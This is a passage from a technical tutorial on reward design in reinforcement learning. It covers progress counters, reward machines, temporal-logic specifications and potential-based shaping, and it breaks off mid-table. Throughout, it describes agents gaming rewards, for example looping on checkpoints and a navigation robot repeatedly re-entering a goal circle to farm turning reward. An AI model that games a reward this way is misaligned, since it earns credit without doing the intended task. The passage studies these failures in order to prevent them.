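The corridor agent loops because the reward for entering A can't depend on whether the agent has been there before. The designer can store this information in a progress record, such as a counter k that starts each episode at 0 and holds the number of checkpoints the agent has completed. Under the next-due rule, the agent earns 1 for entering the next uncompleted checkpoint, which also raises k by one, and earns 0 for every other step.

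An agent that loops on A now earns 1 on its first step, when k goes from 0 to 1. On step 3 it enters A again, but B is due, so it earns nothing for that or any later entry. Its return is 1 at any discount factor. The intended run still earns 2.26 at γ = 0.9, and it beats the loop at every γ between 0 and 1 because it earns the same first reward and then two more. Unlike a finishing bonus or a step cost, the rule has no number for the designer to tune.

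This reward is non-Markovian if the state is only the agent's cell, because the step from cell 0 into A earns 1 the first time and 0 afterwards. It is Markovian if the state also includes the counter k, because the step from cell 0 into A always earns 1 when k = 0 and 0 when k = 1. The counter adds few states. Eight cells and four counter values make 32 pairs, but only 13 can occur. For example, an agent that hasn't reached B can't be beyond cell 3.

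The counter needs few values because the order is fixed. If each checkpoint could earn reward once, in any order, the record would have to store which checkpoints the agent had visited. With three checkpoints, that record would have 8 possible values, compared with 4 for the counter. With twenty, it would have over a million, compared with 21.

The next-due rule ignores a checkpoint that the agent reaches too early, but a designer can use the same record to penalize the early arrival. In *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, Neider, Gaglione and colleagues (2021) use an office grid where an agent earns 100 for visiting places b, d and c in that order and loses 50 if it reaches c before the other two.

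### Who sees the counter?

The next-due rule removes the incentive to loop even if the agent can't see k, because the rule uses k only to calculate the reward. The agent may still need to see k to do the task.

In the corridor, the agent doesn't need a record of progress to choose its moves, since "always move right" is the best policy at every stage. But suppose the agent starts in cell 2, must take a key from cell 4 and must then open a locked door in cell 0. It earns 1 for taking the key and 1 for reaching the door with it. The best run takes six steps and has a return of 0.9 + 0.59 = 1.49 at γ = 0.9. In cell 3, the agent should move right before it has the key and left afterwards. If a fixed rule sends it right in cell 3, it moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 after taking the key. If the rule sends it left, it never gets the key. An agent that tosses a coin in cells 1, 2 and 3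 takes 28 steps on average to get the key and reach the door.

Letting the agent observe the counter solves this problem, because (cell 3, no key) and (cell 3, key) are then different states with different best moves. However, anyone who runs the trained agent must also run the counter, because the policy takes it as input.

An agent with its own memory can manage without seeing the counter, because it can remember having been in cell 4. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model this way on tasks that span a series of images, such as reading the text in each one and later naming the image that contained a certain word. A verifier keeps a graph of subgoals and counts a subgoal only when the evidence for it is valid and all its prerequisites are complete, which extends the next-due rule to tasks with several branches. The model never sees the graph. Earlier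 images drop out of view, so it acts on its instructions, the current image, its tool results and any notes it has saved.

The smaller of two trained models completed every subgoal and gave the correct answer on 15.5 percent of 200 held-out tasks. When the researchers stopped it from saving notes, the rate fell to zero. The notes hold the evidence the model needs for its answer as well as its progress, so the test doesn't show how much remembering progress helps by itself.

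The learning algorithm can use the record even when the policy can't. Chen and colleagues sort actions by how much progress the agent had made before taking them, and judge each action against others from a similar stage of the same task.

Without that help, a memoryless agent can go wrong even in the corridor. Suppose a Q-learning agent sees only its cell and has always moved right. Its estimate for stepping right from cell 0 is 2.26, because it has only taken that step at the start of an episode. Stepping left from A therefore looks worth 0.9 × 2.26 = 2.03, while continuing right is worth 1.40. The agent turns back, although entering A again will earn nothing. These unrewarded entries lower the estimate until the agent goes right again, and then the first step of each new episode raises it. An algorithm that compares the returns of whole episodes avoids this mistake, since always moving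 right earns the most.

| Arrangement | Corridor | Key and door |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the counter | Can learn the best run | Can learn the best run |
| Counter hidden, agent has memory | Can learn the best run | Can learn it if it remembers taking the key |
| Counter hidden, agent has no memory | A good policy exists, but Q-learning drifts away from it | No fixed rule reaches the door with the key |

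### What the theory guarantees

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove proved in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that adding a record works for a broad class of rewards that depend on the past, not just those in corridors. They assume a finite set of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and transitions that depend only on the current state and action. The designer writes the reward as a finite list of logical formulas about the past, each with a number attached, and the agent earns a formula's number whenever that formula is true.

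Small changes in a formula can change how often the agent is rewarded. "The goal holds now" rewards the agent whenever it is in a goal state, which encourages it to stay there. "The goal holds now and has never held before" rewards it only the first time it reaches the goal. "The goal has held at some time" rewards it on every step from the first success onwards. For a robot that answers requests, "the goal holds now and has not held since the last request" rewards one delivery per request.

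Bacchus and colleagues then attach a label to each state that summarises the relevant history. They call the result an expansion of the original problem if it meets three conditions:

- Every original state has a version with an empty history, which serves as a starting point.
- Every action leads to the same original states with the same probabilities as before, and each outcome determines the new label.
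- Every run from a starting point earns the same reward at each step as it did in the original problem, though the reward now depends only on the labelled state.

They prove that a policy for the expansion has the same expected return as the matching policy for the original problem, so the best policy for one gives the best policy for the other. They also give an algorithm that builds an expansion for any reward written in their formulas. The corridor's 13 pairs are a small example of an expansion, with k as the label.

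Their agent can work out the label itself, because it knows where it started and can update the label from each state it observes. This is the formal reason why a hidden counter need not hurt an agent with memory. But their agent also knows the formulas and the transition probabilities, whereas a reinforcement learning agent starts with neither and has to discover which events are worth remembering.

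Toro Icarte and colleagues prove the same equivalence for reward machines, which are small state machines that keep the record and output the reward.

The guarantee doesn't limit the size of the record. If L is the combined length of the formulas, the simplest version of the algorithm may need up to 2^L labels for each state. Some rewards do need that many. To reward an agent whenever a condition held exactly n steps ago, the record must store whether it held on each of the last n steps, which gives 2^n possibilities. Storing the whole history would work for any reward, but as Neider and colleagues point out, there would then be too many states to compute with.

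Penalties for repetition have the same problem. *PokeRL* (2026), which trains an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red, counts the agent's visits to each position in an episode. The agent gets a small penalty for visiting a position more than three times and a larger one for more than five. An exact record would need a count from 0 to 6 for every position, which for 50 positions allows about 10^42 combinations. Unless the agent can see or remember the counts, it can't tell why the same step onto the same tile is penalized on one occasion and not on another.

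### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

Abel and colleagues proved that when the designer adds no record of progress, no Markovian reward can express certain tasks in some environments. Such tasks exist among those defined by a set of acceptable policies, by a ranking of policies, and by a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

The proof assumes a finite environment, deterministic policies that depend only on the state, and a deterministic reward. It treats the discount factor as part of the environment, measures a policy by its return from the starting state, and doesn't cover how the reward affects learning. Choosing the discount factor or the transition probabilities along with the reward doesn't always help.

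Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that constructs a suitable Markovian reward for a given task and finite environment, or determines that none exists. In nearly every setting they tried, some randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies for small environments could not be expressed by such a reward.

The key and the door give a task of this kind. Suppose each run lasts eight steps, starts in cell 2 and doesn't end at the door. A trip to the key and back takes four steps, and so does a trip to the door and back. The designer wants the agent to visit the key and then the door, and ranks that run above visiting the door first or visiting the key twice. Let a be the return from a trip to the key under some Markovian reward over cells, and b the return from a trip to the door. The runs earn:

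- key, then door: a + γ⁴·b
- door, then key: b + γ⁴·a
- key, then key: a + γ⁴·a

Suppose an agent should visit a key and then a door, and receives reward a at the key's cell and b at the door's cell. For any discount factor γ between 0 and 1, key-then-door earns more than door-then-key only if a is greater than b, and more than key-then-key only if b is greater than a, so no Markovian reward over cells can satisfy both. Adding one bit that records whether the agent has the key solves the problem, because the reward for taking the key can then be given only the first time. With a reward of 1 for first taking the key and 1 for reaching the door with it, at γ = 0.9 key-then-door earns 1.49, door-then-key earns 0.59, and key-then-key earns 0.90.

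A record can't remove every limit that Abel and colleagues found. In one of their examples, the designer accepts one policy and rejects another, but the two differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. The agent behaves identically under both, so no reward can separate them, however much history it uses. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) objects to the example for this reason, since its assumptions rule out preferring one of two policies that produce the same sequences of events. The paper also notes that the limits apply to rewards that are Markovian over the environment's own states. Adding a record changes the states, so Abel and colleagues' theorem no longer rules out the task.

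Another way around the limits is to use several Markovian rewards together. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such a combination can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies. But no method covers everything. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares reward machines with other ways of specifying an objective and finds five, including reward machines, that can each express rankings of policies that the other four can't.

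### How repeated credit comes back

A record of progress doesn't prevent repeated rewards if the agent can reverse it. Suppose the first step of a task is to pick up a box that lies at the agent's feet. Picking it up raises k from 0 to 1 and earns 1. If the agent drops the box, k falls back to 0, because the agent has to pick the box up again before it can continue. Picking up the box is then the next step due, so it earns 1 again. An agent that picks up and drops the box forever earns 1/(1 − γ²), or 5.26 at γ = 0.9, the same as the corridor agent earned by looping on A with no record.

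The problem is that k is used both to tell the agent whether it is holding the box now and to determine whether it has already earned credit for picking the box up. The designer can separate these uses by lowering k when the agent drops the box and storing the highest k so far as a second number. If the agent earns reward only when k passes that highest value, the loop earns 1 in total. The agent still has a reason to pick the box up again, because later steps require it. Alternatively, the designer can take the reward back when the agent loses progress, as Chen and colleagues do.

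Resetting the record in the middle of an episode causes the same failure. If the designer treats cell 0 as the start of a new attempt and clears the counter there, the agent can step back from A to cell 0 and earn the reward for A again, for the same 5.26. This could also happen in a game where a character dies and restarts within one episode, if the restart clears the record.

A record can also expire after a delay. Bacchus and colleagues give a formula that rewards a goal at most once in a set number of steps. Suppose each corridor checkpoint earns a reward of 1 again once ten steps have passed since it last did. At γ = 0.9, looping on A alone no longer beats finishing, because it earns 1.54 and finishing earns 2.26. But going back and forth between A and B, collecting each every ten steps, earns 2.65, which is still more than finishing.

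*OVRL-V2* (2023) trained a simulated robot to find the place where a photograph was taken and stop within a metre of it. The reward, taken from earlier work, included a term for turning towards the goal inside that one-metre circle. Inside the circle, turning away lost as much reward as turning back gained, so spinning on the spot gained nothing. Turning outside the circle did not affect the reward. The robot learned to enter the circle facing away, turn towards the goal, leave, turn round outside and enter again. Its training reward rose sharply while its success rate in unfamiliar buildings fell. Once the researchers corrected the reward, performance improved steadily.

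No counter was reset in this case, but leaving the circle had the same effect because the robot could then undo its turn without losing the reward.

An agent can still be rewarded repeatedly for the same step, even if the counter never falls, when it earns the counter's value instead of a reward for each increase. If the corridor agent earns the counter's value, k, on every step, then at γ = 0.9 going straight to C earns 8.26. Going to B and never reaching C earns 17.29, because the agent keeps collecting 2 per step, while reaching C would end the episode.

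Chen and colleagues tested a similar choice. They rewarded one version of their agent at every step for its current level of progress, and another only for the change in progress. Over 500 tasks, the version rewarded for change completed 25.8 percent and the version rewarded for level completed 22.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of 1.0 to 5.6 points. An agent with no progress reward completed 23.8 percent, so rewarding the level seems to have been slightly worse than not rewarding progress. The gaps are small, and the comparison used only the smaller model.

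Enforcing the order of subgoals made less difference than that. When the researchers removed every prerequisite from the training reward, the agent still completed 25.2 percent. Evidently, an agent can learn much of the order without a reward that enforces it, at least on tasks where later steps need the results of earlier ones.

### Checking every closed path

Adding up the rewards on a round trip, as in the bicycle example, also works for rewards that use a record. A path is closed only if both the state and the record end as they began. The designer can draw each pair of state and record as a point and each possible step as an arrow labeled with its reward, then check that no closed path has a positive total reward the designer did not intend. Only closed paths that repeat no point before returning to the start need checking, because all others can be split into these.

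| Reward rule | Closed path | Total per lap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every checkpoint visit | cell 0 → A → cell 0 | 1 |
| Next-due rule, counter never falls | (cell 0, k = 1) → (A, k = 1) → (cell 0, k = 1) | 0 |
| Next-due rule, counter resets in cell 0 | (cell 0, k = 0) → (A, k = 1) → (cell 0, k = 0) | 1 |
| Next-due rule, dropping the box lowers the counter | (box on floor, k = 0) → (box held, k = 1) → (box on floor, k = 0) | 1 |
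| Reward of k on every step | (A, k = 1) → (cell 0, k = 1) → (A, k = 1) | 2 |

If the counter k never falls, every closed path earns zero reward, however many checkpoints the task has and whatever its layout. A closed path ends with the same k it started with, so if k can't fall, it can't have risen along the way either, and the agent earns reward only when k rises. A designer can rule out repeated payment this way without listing the paths. In a large environment, a designer who rewards only rises in k can start by checking the rules that lower or reset it, because any closed path that earns reward must use one of them.

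The test also needs judgement about which profits are intended. A coffee robot that earns 1 for the first delivery after each request repeats a profitable closed path all day, as the designer intends. But if the robot can press the request button, it can earn rewards indefinitely by ordering coffee itself and delivering it. The path is the same in both cases, so the designer has to check which steps the agent controls.

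Bonuses for good behaviour also need to be checked for repeated rewards. The agent in *PokeRL* gets a penalty when it repeats a short pattern of actions and a small bonus when it breaks out of one. It could start a pattern just to earn the bonus for breaking it, so the scheme is safe only if the penalties for repeating the pattern add up to more than the bonus.

When a path contains both rewards and penalties, the designer also has to discount the later ones, because a reward now and an equal penalty later don't quite cancel.

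When the environment is too large to map and the record of progress can fall, some paths will go unchecked. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) suggests watching what a trained agent does and asking whether the reward encourages any undesirable behaviour that appears. One warning sign is a reward that keeps rising after the success rate has begun to fall, as it did for the robot with the photograph.

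## How does a reward machine state the required order?

A counter is enough for the corridor because its steps come in one fixed order. Other tasks have forbidden events, alternative routes, or steps that the agent can take in any order. A designer who adds another variable to the reward code for each of these soon has a rule that is hard to check. A reward machine puts the whole rule in one place. It is a finite-state machine, meaning a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. As Toro Icarte and colleagues define it, it has five parts:

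- a finite set of machine states U, each standing for a stage of the task
- an initial state u₀, in which every episode starts
- a set of terminal states F, which end the episode (this set can be empty)
- a transition function δᵤ, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the events that have just occurred
- a reward output δᵣ, which gives the reward from the same information

A separate labelling function, L(s, a, s′), supplies the events. It takes a single environment step and returns the set of events that occurred on it, which may be empty. In the corridor, it returns A when the agent enters cell 1, B for cell 4 and C for cell 7. Because its input is only one step, any information about the past has to be in the machine state.

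The next-due rule for the corridor needs three machine states and an end state. Each table entry gives the reward, followed by the next machine state.

| Machine state | Agent enters A | Agent enters B | Agent enters C | No event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (A is due) | 1, go to u₁ | 0, stay | 0, stay | 0, stay |
| u₁ (B is due) | 0, stay | 1, go to u₂ | 0, stay | 0, stay |
| u₂ (C is due) | 0, stay | 0, stay | 1, end | 0, stay |

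Here is the machine on the two histories from earlier, the loop on A and the intended run.

| Step | Loop enters | Machine state after | Reward | Intended run enters | Machine state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | u₁ | 1 | A | u₁ | 1 |
| 2 | cell 0 | u₁ | 0 | cell 2 | u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | A | u₁ | 0 | cell 3 | u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | cell 0 | u₁ | 0 | B | u₂ | 1 |
| 5 | A | u₁ | 0 | cell 5 | u₂ | 0 |
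| 6 | cell 0 | u₁ | 0 | cell 6 | u₂ | 0 |
| 7 | A | u₁ | 0 | C | end | 1 |

The labelling function outputs the same event, A, on steps 1 and 3 of the loop. The reward differs because the machine has moved to u₁ by step 3, and no event takes it back to u₀. The returns are the same as with the counter.

Writing a reward as a machine doesn't prevent loops by itself. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. The corridor's original reward is such a machine. Its single state gives a reward of 1 for A, B or C, so the loop on A still earns 5.26.

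### The coffee task

In the office world described earlier, the agent should bring coffee to the office without stepping on a decoration. Toro Icarte and colleagues write this task as a reward machine with two states and an end state.

| Machine state | Decoration | Coffee | Office | No event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | 0, end | 0, go to u₁ | 0, stay | 0, stay |
| u₁ (has coffee) | 0, end | 0, stay | 1, end | 0, stay |

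Suppose the agent goes to the office, then to the coffee machine, then back to the office. The first visit to the office earns nothing because the reward machine is in u₀. Picking up the coffee also earns nothing, but it moves the reward machine to u₁. The second visit to the office then earns 1 and ends the episode. If the agent steps on a decoration at any point, the episode ends with a reward of 0.

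Two events can occur on the same step, so the designer has to decide which one counts. Toro Icarte and colleagues do this by labelling each transition with a logical condition. The transition that earns a reward of 1 requires "office and not decoration", so a step that triggered both events would count as a failure.

An agent that breaks a decoration gets no penalty but loses its chance of earning 1, which is enough to discourage it as long as nothing else in the task earns a negative reward. If the designer added a negative reward for each step, the agent could break a decoration to avoid further penalties, just as it could by leaving through the door in cell 0.

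### Why the pair of states is enough

The machine state does for the office reward what the counter did for the corridor's: the reward becomes Markovian once the state is the pair (s, u), where s is the environment state and u the machine state. The next machine state depends only on u and the events, and the events depend only on the latest step. So the current pair and the action fix the probability of every next pair:

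p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The reward for a step depends only on u and that step, so the pairs of s and u form an ordinary Markov decision process. Any standard learning algorithm can train on them, provided the agent observes u as well as s. For the corridor, these are the 13 pairs of cell and counter value from before.

In the full definition, each machine state has its own reward function over s, a and s′, so the reward doesn't have to be a fixed number. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this for a simulated running robot, which receives a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points and a small penalty for the force it applies at its joints. The penalty depends on the action, so a table of events and numbers can't express it.

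### One notation for different rules

Changing a few entries in the table changes the rule. Suppose that A, B and C are in an open room instead of a corridor, so the agent can visit them in any order, and that the episode ends only when the machine reaches a terminal state.

To enforce a strict order, the designer changes the next-due machine so that reaching any checkpoint other than the one due ends the episode with no reward. If the agent may visit the checkpoints in any order, the machine needs a state for each set of checkpoints already visited, and it gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent reaches each checkpoint. For laps, the machine gives a reward of 1 only when the agent reaches C after visiting A and then B, and it then returns to u₀ instead of ending.

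The table gives the total undiscounted reward from four sequences of visits.

| Rule | States before the end | A, A, B, C | B, A, B, C | C, B, A | A, B, C, A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every visit | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Next due | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Strict order | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Any order, each once | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Laps | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues use the strict rule in a test called water world, where the agent moves among bouncing coloured balls. In one task it must touch red, green and blue in that order, and it fails if it touches any other ball on the way.

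A strict order prevents loops because a second visit to A ends the episode, but it makes the task much harder to learn by trial and error. If an untrained agent is equally likely to come to each of the three checkpoints next, it completes the strict task in one of every 27 attempts on average. Under the next-due rule, it finishes after an average of nine visits, because a mistake only delays it. A strict rule therefore makes most sense when a wrong step does harm, such as breaking a decoration.

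The lap rule is the only one here that should give an agent the same reward repeatedly. The machine for the running robot has no terminal states, so the agent can keep earning reward until the episode ends. Reaching the same point twice in a row earns nothing extra, because after the first visit the machine changes state only when the robot reaches the other point.

The same idea would break the tie in the boat race, where stepping on and off one arrow earned as much as sailing round the ring. If each of the four arrows gives its reward of 3 only when it is next due, and the first becomes due again after the fourth, sailing round the ring still earns 50 over 100 steps. An agent that keeps stepping on and off the first arrow earns 3 once and loses 100 in step penalties, for a total of −97.

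The designer has to place enough checkpoints that a full lap in the intended direction is the fastest way to reach them in order. If a ring had only two, a quarter of the way round from each other, and the agent could enter them from either side, it could go back and forth along the short stretch between them and get credit for a lap after travelling half the length of one. Three evenly spaced checkpoints are enough. Going the wrong way then takes two full turns per credited lap, because the agent always passes a checkpoint that isn't due before it reaches the one that is.

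Many tasks are only partly ordered. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' Minecraft-like grid, the agent makes a bridge by getting iron and wood, in either order, and then using a factory. An earlier method described such tasks as fixed sequences, so it would have had to fix one order for the iron and wood. The reward machine allows both orders because it has one path through "has iron" and another through "has wood", and they meet in a state where the agent has both.

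### What a finite machine can't count

A reward machine can distinguish two histories only if they leave it in different states. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, this means it can express a reward that depends on the past only through a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. These patterns can describe "A, then anything, then B" but not "as many visits to B as to A".

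A reward machine with a finite number of states cannot check that two counts match if the counts have no limit. Suppose an agent picks up any number of parcels at A and should earn 1 for delivering exactly as many to B. If the machine has ten states, at least two of the counts from 1 to 11, say 4 and 9, must leave it in the same state. From then on it treats the two cases identically, so if it rewards the agent for delivering four parcels after picking up four, it also wrongly rewards the agent for delivering four after picking up nine. The same argument works for any finite number of states.

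A large enough machine can handle any fixed maximum number of parcels. Every real episode ends, so there is always some maximum, and in practice the limits are the machine's size and the effort of building it.

Two extensions from 2025 add memory to the machine. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a list in which the machine can read, add or remove only the top item. In the paper's example, the agent goes into a maze to find a treasure and must return by the same path. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in. On the way back, each move must be the opposite of the top item, which the machine then removes. No single ordinary reward machine can do this for paths of every length.

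The stack increases the number of states that the agent may have to learn about. With four directions and paths of up to ten moves, it can hold about 1.4 million sequences. In the maze, however, the top item alone determines the agent's next move on the way back, so the agent only has to distinguish at most five possibilities. Varricchione and colleagues tested mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 cells. The agent that saw only the top item learned all three, while the agent that saw the whole stack learned only the smallest.

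They also tried a machine that stores numbers in counters instead of using a stack. With two or more counters, it can express any rule that a computer can check, so it is more general than a machine with a stack. But it had to encode the path as one enormous number, and one of its two agents learned only the smallest maze while the other learned none. The encoding took many operations per step and the experiment limited running time, so slow bookkeeping partly explains the poor results.

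Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, replace the machine with a specification in a language that engineers use to check running programs. The language has variables, so a rule can store a number and compare it with something later. In one of their tasks, the agent reads a number N at A, visits B and C, and then visits D exactly N times. Their agent learned this for N up to 10. The counter-based agents learned it only up to 3, because Donnelly and colleagues had not defined events for them beyond that. The comparison therefore shows how much work the language saves the designer, but gives little evidence about which method learns better.

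Even with a short specification, the agent has to behave differently for each stored value, so the task is no smaller. If the values have no limit, the number of states is also unlimited, and Donnelly and colleagues note that standard table-based learning is then not guaranteed to converge. They kept the values finite in their experiments.

One of their options could also bring back repeated credit. They suggest an extra reward whenever the stored specification changes, treating the change as a sign of progress. If the agent may visit A any number of times and the specification counts the visits, every visit changes the count. The reward as written would then go to each visit, and the agent could keep returning to A. This didn't come up in their experiments with that reward because the agent had to visit A only once.

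### How many states a task needs

Ten steps in a fixed order need 11 machine states, including the one for the finished task. With other orders the number grows quickly.

| Ten steps | Machine states |
|---|---|
| One fixed order | 11 |
| Two chains of five, which the agent can interleave | 36 |
| Five ordered pairs, in any order | 243 |
| Any order | 1,024 |
| Any order, with a separate state for each sequence of completed steps | 9,864,101 |

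A chain of five steps has six stages of progress, and the stages of independent chains multiply, so two chains need 6 × 6 = 36 states. If the ten steps can be done in any order, the machine needs a state for each set of completed steps, or 1,024 in total. No design can use fewer. For any two different sets, some step is in one and missing from the other, so the same further steps can finish the task from the first set but leave that step undone from the second. The machine must therefore be in a different state for each set.

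In a grid of 100 cells, a task with ten ordered steps has at most 1,100 pairs of cell and machine state, while a task with ten unordered steps has up to 102,400. An agent that learns a separate estimate for each pair relearns much the same thing many times, because the route to the third checkpoint hardly depends on which others it has visited.

The case in the last row of the table comes up in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025), which studies a delivery task where an agent collects boxes one at a time and takes each to a station. The user can write the task compactly, with a variable for the number of boxes left, but a program must then expand it into an ordinary reward machine. The expanded machine has a branch for each order of collection, even where two orders leave the same work to do.

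They remove this waste in two stages. First, they label each machine state with its agenda, the set of subtasks still to do, and merge states that have the same label. Then they split each state with several remaining subtasks into coupled states, one for each subtask. The agent occupies all the coupled states at once, so it can learn about every remaining subtask from a single step in the environment.

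The agent learns one low-level policy per subtask, so the number of policies grows only linearly with the number of subtasks. To choose the next subtask, it looks up the fewest steps it has needed to finish the whole task from each coupled state. In the two-box example, the fewest steps are 10 if it starts with box 2 and 12 if it starts with box 1, so it goes for box 2. The lookup table still grows exponentially, and for ten unordered subtasks it would have 5,120 entries. But each entry is one number, whereas an ordinary machine state needs an estimate for every cell and action.

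Levina and colleagues compared this method with existing ones on three problems: deliveries of two to eight boxes in a 10×10 grid, coffee deliveries to two to six offices, and water-world tasks with two to five balls. It converged fastest on all three. Each run had at most 16 gigabytes of memory, and the ordinary reward machines ran out when there were more than five boxes.

If the agent earns a fixed reward for each subtask, it learns to finish each one as fast as possible, even when that leaves it badly placed for the next. Levina and colleagues therefore base the reward for a subtask on the length of the whole episode, and give the full reward only for matching the shortest episode so far. When they removed this adjustment in water world, where the agent may need to slow down before touching a ball, the agent settled on worse behaviour. They claim the method finds the best solution only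 in deterministic environments, and all their tasks had at most eight unordered subtasks.

### Orders stricter than the task needs

Requiring one order keeps the machine small but may rule out the best way of doing the task. Suppose the corridor agent starts in cell 6 and only has to visit A and B, in either order. Walking left, it reaches B after two steps and A after five, which completes the task. A next-due machine with A first gives no reward for visiting B on the way, so the agent has to walk back to B and needs eight steps in total. Under a strict-order machine with A first, the task is impossible, because the agent can't get to A without passing B.

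In both cases, a learning algorithm that worked perfectly would find the best policy for the machine, which may not be the best policy for the task. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by generating the machine from every plan that would achieve the goal.

The designer describes the task as a list of high-level actions, each with the conditions it requires and the effects it has. For example, to build a bridge, the agent can combine wood and iron in a factory or wood and grass in a toolshed. A planning program finds all the partial-order plans, which fix the order of two actions only when one depends on the other. The bridge task has two such plans, and each allows two sequences because the agent can collect the materials in either order. The reward machine tracks the agent's progress through any of the four sequences. The agent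 receives a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the goal.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under this machine is at least as good, from every starting state, as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan. A single partial-order plan is at least as good as any one sequence it allows. They also prove that the policy is the best possible for the task if the description is complete enough. For example, if the designer leaves out the fact that grass can make a bridge, the machine can't reward the agent for making one that way.

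The researchers tested the idea on three tasks in a 41×41 grid, with ten maps per task and 10 million training steps per agent. The agent with all the plans ended up with higher rewards than the agents with one plan each. On one map where the agent had to get gold or a gem, it went for the gem and took 60 steps. An agent that could only use a rope bridge to get the gold took 63, and one that could only use an iron bridge had not learned to complete the task by the end of training. The researchers had picked maps on which different plans suit different starting points, so the gain would probably be smaller where one plan is nearly always best.

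Training also took longer with the flexible machine in every task. The machine has more states, and in the worst case the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of actions. Varricchione and colleagues recommend it when the quality of the final behaviour matters most. A designer who cares more about training time could use a single partial-order plan, which at least doesn't impose an order on steps that don't depend on each other.

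### Writing the rule as a formula

A designer can also write the rule as a logical formula and have a program build the machine. The usual language is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". "F p" means that p happens eventually, "G p" that p always holds, "X p" that p holds at the next step, and "p U q" that p holds until q does. The corridor's order is

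F(A and F(B and F C)),

which means that A eventually happens, that B happens after it, and that C happens after that.

Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, propose translating languages like this into a common form, the reward machine. According to *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), their method first turns the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a state machine that accepts exactly the histories that satisfy the formula, and then turns the automaton into a reward machine.

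One way to build the automaton is to work out, after each event, what part of the formula remains to be satisfied. At the start of the corridor, what remains is the whole formula. After A it is F(B and F C), after B it is F C, and after C nothing remains. Each distinct remainder becomes a state, which gives u₀, u₁, u₂ and the end, the same machine as in the first table. In the coffee task, stepping on a decoration leaves a formula that no later event can satisfy, which becomes the failure state.

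This works only for formulas that a finite history can settle. No finite history can confirm "the agent visits A again and again forever", so there is never a moment to give the reward. *Skill Machines* (2022) therefore uses only the parts of LTL that correspond to regular expressions, and *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) notes that reward machines cover both LTL over finite histories and regular expressions. These formulas therefore can't express the parcel-counting task either.

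The program also has to prevent repeated rewards, because "A has eventually happened" stays true after the first visit to A, like one of Bacchus and colleagues' formulas about the past. It can do this by making the accepting state terminal.

Formulas are easy to combine, but the machines built from them can grow large. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) builds a machine piece by piece for a version of LTL in which later events count for less. For "not φ", it keeps the states and transitions of the machine for φ and changes only the rewards. For "φ₁ or φ₂", it combines the machines for φ₁ and φ₂, and the result may need a state for each pair of their states.

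Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) object in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* that automatic translation typically produces machines so large that nobody can see the original task in them. They suggest writing a small machine by hand and using formulas only to define its events. Their formulas are in signal temporal logic, which describes quantities that change over time, such as the distance to the nearest car. Each formula also gets a score for the margin by which it holds or fails. For the rule "distance above 10 metres", a distance of 12 metres scores 2 and a distance of 7 metres scores −3.

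This moves some of the memory from the machine to the labelling function, which then depends on the history so far instead of a single step. The machine state and the environment state together may then not be enough to predict the reward. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues address this by using formulas that cover only short stretches of time and by letting the agent observe the formulas' scores.

According to *Skill Machines*, a machine compiled from a formula in the usual way gives a reward of 1 when the formula is first satisfied and 0 at every other step. In the corridor, the agent is therefore rewarded only once, at C. The machine still records that the agent has reached A or B, but gives no reward for either. A designer who wants to guide the agent has to add intermediate rewards without letting it collect them repeatedly by looping.

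## How can intermediate rewards be made to cancel around a loop?

A designer can guide the agent with rewards that it has to give back if it undoes its progress. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out the exact form in 1999 and named it potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how far along the task that state is. On every step from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward on top of the task's own:

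F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Take the corridor again, with a reward of 1 for entering C and nothing for A or B. Let the potential be k, the number of checkpoints completed so far, and let it be 0 once the episode has ended. At γ = 0.9, the loop on A and the intended run receive these shaping rewards:

| Step | Weight | Loop on A: k after | Shaping reward | Intended run: k after | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
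| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 1 | −0.1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 1 | −0.1 | 2 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 0.590 | 1 | −0.1 | 2 | −0.2 |
| 7 | 0.531 | 1 | −0.1 | end | −2 |

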